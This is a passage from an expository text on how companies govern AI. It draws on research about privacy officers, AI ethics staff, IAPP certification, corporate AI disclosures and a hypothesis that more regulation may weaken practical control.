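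The best evidence that consultants can help comes from an experiment in Indian textile factories. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues randomly chose some factories to receive several months of free help from an international consultancy, while the others got only a short diagnosis. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports that the help raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year. When the researchers returned years later, the factories that had received the help had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the others.

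Many employers know as little about testing algorithms as those factories knew about quality control, so good advice could help them just as much. But the factories could tell whether the advice was working by counting defects in their cloth. An employer rarely learns how the applicants its software rejected would have done in the job, so it can judge the quality of a consultant's report much more easily than it can tell whether the advice made its hiring fairer.

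## AI governance officers and ethics staff inside companies

Consultants leave when their contracts end, so many companies also employ their own specialists. AI governance officers track a company's AI systems, interpret the rules that apply to them and organize reviews. Ethics staff work with product teams to find and fix problems such as bias. The closest precedent for these jobs is the corporate privacy officer, and researchers disagree about how much privacy officers have protected people.

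### Privacy officers as a precedent

In a 1994 study of seven American companies, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that few gave privacy any attention. One manager said that he and his colleagues rarely knew the right answer, so "we just try something." By the 2010s many large companies had a chief privacy officer, although the United States still had no general privacy law.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders. The officers treated the law as a minimum because it often didn't cover the decisions they faced, so they also asked what customers would expect. Suppose users share their location with a weather app to get the local forecast. The app's privacy notice may legally allow its maker to sell records of their movements, but a privacy officer who thought this way would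 object because users wouldn't expect the sale.

Bamberger and Mulligan argued that several outside pressures had given vague privacy law a more concrete meaning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punished companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and state laws required companies to notify people whose data they had lost. Privacy officers followed the FTC's cases closely and developed common practices through a growing professional network. The most effective officers had direct access to top executives and relied on trained staff inside each business unit, who could spot problems while a product was still being designed.

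*Privacy in Europe* (2013), by the same two scholars, compared countries. Spanish companies mostly treated privacy as compliance, and their privacy officers tended to work in isolation. German officers had broader responsibilities and, like the Americans, thought about more than compliance. This supports the argument that professionals can do more under a flexible law than under a detailed one, provided someone outside the company is watching.

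Their evidence came from more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe, along with organization charts, internal documents and conversations with engineers. But they deliberately chose the field's leading companies and did not claim that others behaved the same way.

In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman looked further down the organization, drawing on interviews with forty engineers and lawyers. Many of the engineers thought privacy meant encryption, or giving users a notice to read. Few remembered ever meeting a lawyer or privacy specialist one-on-one to discuss their work. His examples include Snapchat, which promised disappearing messages but until October 2013 stored videos in an unprotected part of the phone, where recipients could find and keep them.

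In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that much privacy compliance work had become paperwork. Privacy staff and in-house lawyers at three major American technology companies told him that they often relied on checklists. The law asks companies to consider the risks that data collection poses to people, but he found that many privacy programs focused on the company's own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A company with such a program might fill in a privacy impact assessment mainly to have something to show a regulator. Waldman saw this as legal endogeneity, the process Edelman had found in employment law.

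A privacy lawyer told Axios in *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that it was wrong to conclude that assessments don't work. Waldman concedes that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and that the threat of a fine of 4 percent of global revenue can get executives to listen to them. He also acknowledges that his samples were no more representative than Bamberger and Mulligan's.

The two accounts are largely compatible because the researchers interviewed people in different jobs. A privacy officer can sincerely want to protect customers while an engineer at the same company has never heard from her. Both accounts also point to regulatory pressure as a remedy. Some of the officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers, and Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy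 into their products. The professional network spread ideas about good practice, but those ideas seem to have reached products more often when a regulator had forced the company to pay attention.

### The privacy profession moves into AI

Much of the network that Bamberger and Mulligan described runs through the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The IAPP had more than 6,500 members at its tenth anniversary, according to the law firm Hunton's *IAPP Explores the Future of the Privacy Profession*, and over 12,000 by 2013. It has given awards to both sides of the argument about its members. Bamberger and Mulligan received its 2016 leadership award, and Mulligan told the audience that earlier debates had missed "the crucial role of the privacy professional," according to the IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*. A year later, *Designing Without Privacy*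 won the association's best-paper award at a scholars' conference.

The IAPP has since expanded into AI governance with training, conferences and surveys of the profession. Since 2024 it has also offered an exam for certification as an Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. A person keeps this certification when she changes jobs, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which applies to an organization. It is evidence that she has learned about the relevant laws, standards and risks, but not that her employer will let her delay a launch.

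Personal certification leads directly to what DiMaggio and Powell called normative isomorphism, because officers who studied for the same exam are likely to use similar lists of risks and similar forms wherever they work. This could help a company whose officer would otherwise have started from nothing, but it could also spread the weaknesses of the privacy profession. Waldman's examples of advice focused on the company's own risk included IAPP webinars and a study the IAPP published with a compliance firm. An officer with the same focus might see a biased hiring tool mainly as a possible lawsuit and lose interest in it once the lawyers were satisfied.

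Privacy staff have taken on some of the work of governing AI. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined what 2,972 companies disclose about AI and found that 31 percent reported a team or other resource for governing it. Among those companies, the most commonly named resource was the data protection officer, at 11 percent. Only 3.8 percent of all the companies reported an AI ethics committee. Giving the job to the privacy officer is sensible for a small company that can't afford another specialist, but someone who knows data protection law may know little about testing a model for errors.

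The association also helps researchers find people who do this work, as it did when researchers at Ohio State University surveyed companies about responsible AI management. But recruiting through a professional body mostly reaches companies that already employ the professionals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have an AI governance officer. If 60 of those companies answer a survey, and only 30 of the other 900 do, two-thirds of the respondents will have an officer, although only a tenth of all companies do. Such a survey can show what active companies do, but not how common their practices are.

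### What gets in the way of ethics staff

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed people with the most sensitive stories.

Most interviewees said product teams were friendly and liked the idea of ethical AI, but the teams had launch dates to meet. Executives set those dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether anyone had time for a fairness test. Ethics staff usually had no power to require one. One former ethics worker said sometimes no vice president would back her team if it got in the way of a launch.

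Timing made this worse, because product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model. Suppose a team has twelve weeks until launch, and an ethics reviewer finds that its training data includes too few older people. Collecting more data and retraining the model takes five weeks. The team can still launch on time if she finds the problem in week 2, but if she finds it in week 11, fixing it delays the launch by four weeks, and she will need support from someone very senior to get that delay accepted.

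Companies also reward what they can measure, such as revenue or the number of monthly users, and a harm may not show up in such numbers. For example, if a login system fails for 11 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of users and for 1 percent of everyone else, its overall failure rate is only 2 percent. When ethics staff offered tools that reveal such differences, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no agreed answer. One intern had to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing users down to prevent it, but he never saw anyone produce such evidence.

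Frequent reorganizations disrupted the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried.

Few companies had a formal process for stopping a product, so anyone who wanted to stop one had to take the risk personally. Interviewees worried about their careers, and several said the pressure fell hardest on women and people of color. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection.

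Some product teams barely knew that ethics staff existed. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because such problems "rarely surface." But academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

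### How some of them changed products

Ethics staff had more success when they presented a problem as a product defect. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. A speech recognition system that often misunderstands people with a regional accent is unfair to them, but it also works badly, so an engineer can fix it without taking a position on fairness. Others made easy-to-use testing tools, or found out whose opinion mattered most on a team and made sure that person came to the meeting.

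A few interviewees worked at companies with a stronger process, where every product team had to complete an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve any use the assessment classed as sensitive. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists, but they pointed out that a checklist can alert an expert who then starts a proper conversation. Waldman's criticism of checklists is therefore weaker where the answers can trigger review by a committee that can refuse approval.

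Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, reached similar conclusions from interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies in the United States. Their interviewees could get products changed by appealing to quality or regulation, which limited them to problems they could describe in those terms. If an AI companion app worked as designed and broke no law but made lonely teenagers more dependent on it, neither argument would help an employee who objected. Interviewees also found it hard to explain speculative harms to product teams, which is a disadvantage for anyone worried about a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

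Both studies depend on what ethics staff said about their own work, and a product manager might describe the same meetings differently. The interviewees had a reason to want more authority. But they also had reason to exaggerate their successes, yet they mostly described obstacles. The studies are good evidence that a company can employ conscientious specialists and still ignore them, but not of how often this happens.

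### Pressure from the public and pressure from competitors

In *Doing versus saying*, Bughin (2025) examined large global firms and found that only a small minority had put responsible AI into practice extensively. Companies under social pressure were more likely to design a program but not more likely to carry it out, while competitive pressure was associated with implementation rather than design.

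Meyer and Rowan would have predicted the first result. Outside critics can see whether a company has published principles, so publishing them is the quickest way to answer criticism. The second result is more surprising, since ethics staff blamed competition for the deadlines that defeated them. Competition may favor safeguards that help sell a product, such as better accuracy for customers with different accents, and work against those that delay it. That would also explain why staff who talked about quality got further than those who talked about ethics.

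These are associations, so they don't prove that either kind of pressure caused the difference. *Doing versus saying* also found that companies with better data, technical systems and AI talent did more at every stage, from designing a program to using it widely. Such companies may simply be better at carrying out any plan.

### What companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data cover more companies but include only what those companies make public. The researchers chose large employers across 11 sectors and used a language model to record only the practices that the companies explicitly described in their annual reports, policies and websites. Analysts checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

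| What the company discloses | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A way to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| Alignment with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
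| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Sixteen times as many companies disclose an AI strategy as disclose a register of the models it is meant to govern. A company can't be sure it has reviewed all its models without a list of them.

More than half of the companies behind the 13 percent figure cited the EU's AI Act. Because the Act is a law, a company that says it follows it may only mean that it intends to obey the law, which is a weaker commitment than adopting a voluntary standard. The researchers also wouldn't count a company that complies fully with the Act but never mentions it in an annual report. The share varied widely by sector, from 34.4 percent in communication services to 2.9 percent in energy.

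Like the documents the White House signatories published, these disclosures can overstate or understate what companies do. A company can truthfully report a responsible AI team that most of its product managers have never heard of, or keep quiet about a strict internal review because its lawyers fear a public promise will be used against it in court. The researchers recorded unclear or incomplete disclosures as "insufficient information," so a low figure doesn't prove the practice is rare.

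The two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose 40 of 100 companies have a working review process, but only 15 of them describe it in public. Another 10 describe a process that exists only on paper. A researcher who reads all the documents will count 25 companies instead of 40, and 10 of those 25 have no working process.

Company size further complicates the comparison. Among the largest companies, 16.4 percent disclosed independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 percent of the smallest. Large companies probably do have more specialists, but they also publish longer reports and employ people to write them, so part of the gap may come from fuller reporting.

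Surveys can reveal practices that companies don't publish. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) surveyed 1,000 organizations in 20 industries and 19 regions to measure how mature their responsible AI programs were. The results depend on respondents describing their organizations' practices accurately, and a respondent may be the person who runs the program. A stronger test would compare the answers with internal records, such as the number of products that a review had changed or stopped in the past year.

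### Could more regulation mean less control?

Most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted more regulation, especially with fines, because it would give executives a reason to listen to them. Some worried about rules that would treat every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect data on their users' race and sex. Frimpong (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggesting that as rules multiply, companies may add committees, policies and reports while losing practical control of their AI.

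He proposes four ways this could happen. Authority may be spread across departments, and new committees may have no power over decisions. A company may depend on outside suppliers' AI, which it can't inspect or change, even though it remains responsible for the results. Finally, so many people may have a say that nobody acts.

Suppose a bank's lending model starts rejecting far too many qualified applicants. The technology team notices but needs approval from the compliance, legal, risk and data departments before switching it off. If each department takes two days and they decide in turn, the model runs for eight more days. If the bank rents the model from a supplier, it may be able to stop using the model but not repair it.

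Frimpong doesn't test this hypothesis or claim that it applies to every organization. The available evidence points mostly the other way. Waldman found that strong regulatory intervention had helped companies build privacy into their products, and the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could invoke regulation to get products changed. But those studies concern companies where ethics and privacy staff had too little authority, so they are weaker evidence about a bank or hospital that already has several layers of oversight, where Frimpong expects the problem to be worst.

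The effect may also depend on what a rule requires. A law that makes a company name one person who can switch off a system would concentrate authority, while one that requires five departments to sign a form could scatter it. Researchers could test the hypothesis by timing how long a company takes to shut down a faulty system in drills before and after a new rule takes effect. Frimpong would have his first real evidence if the number of committees grew and shutdowns became slower compared with similar companies that the rule didn't cover.
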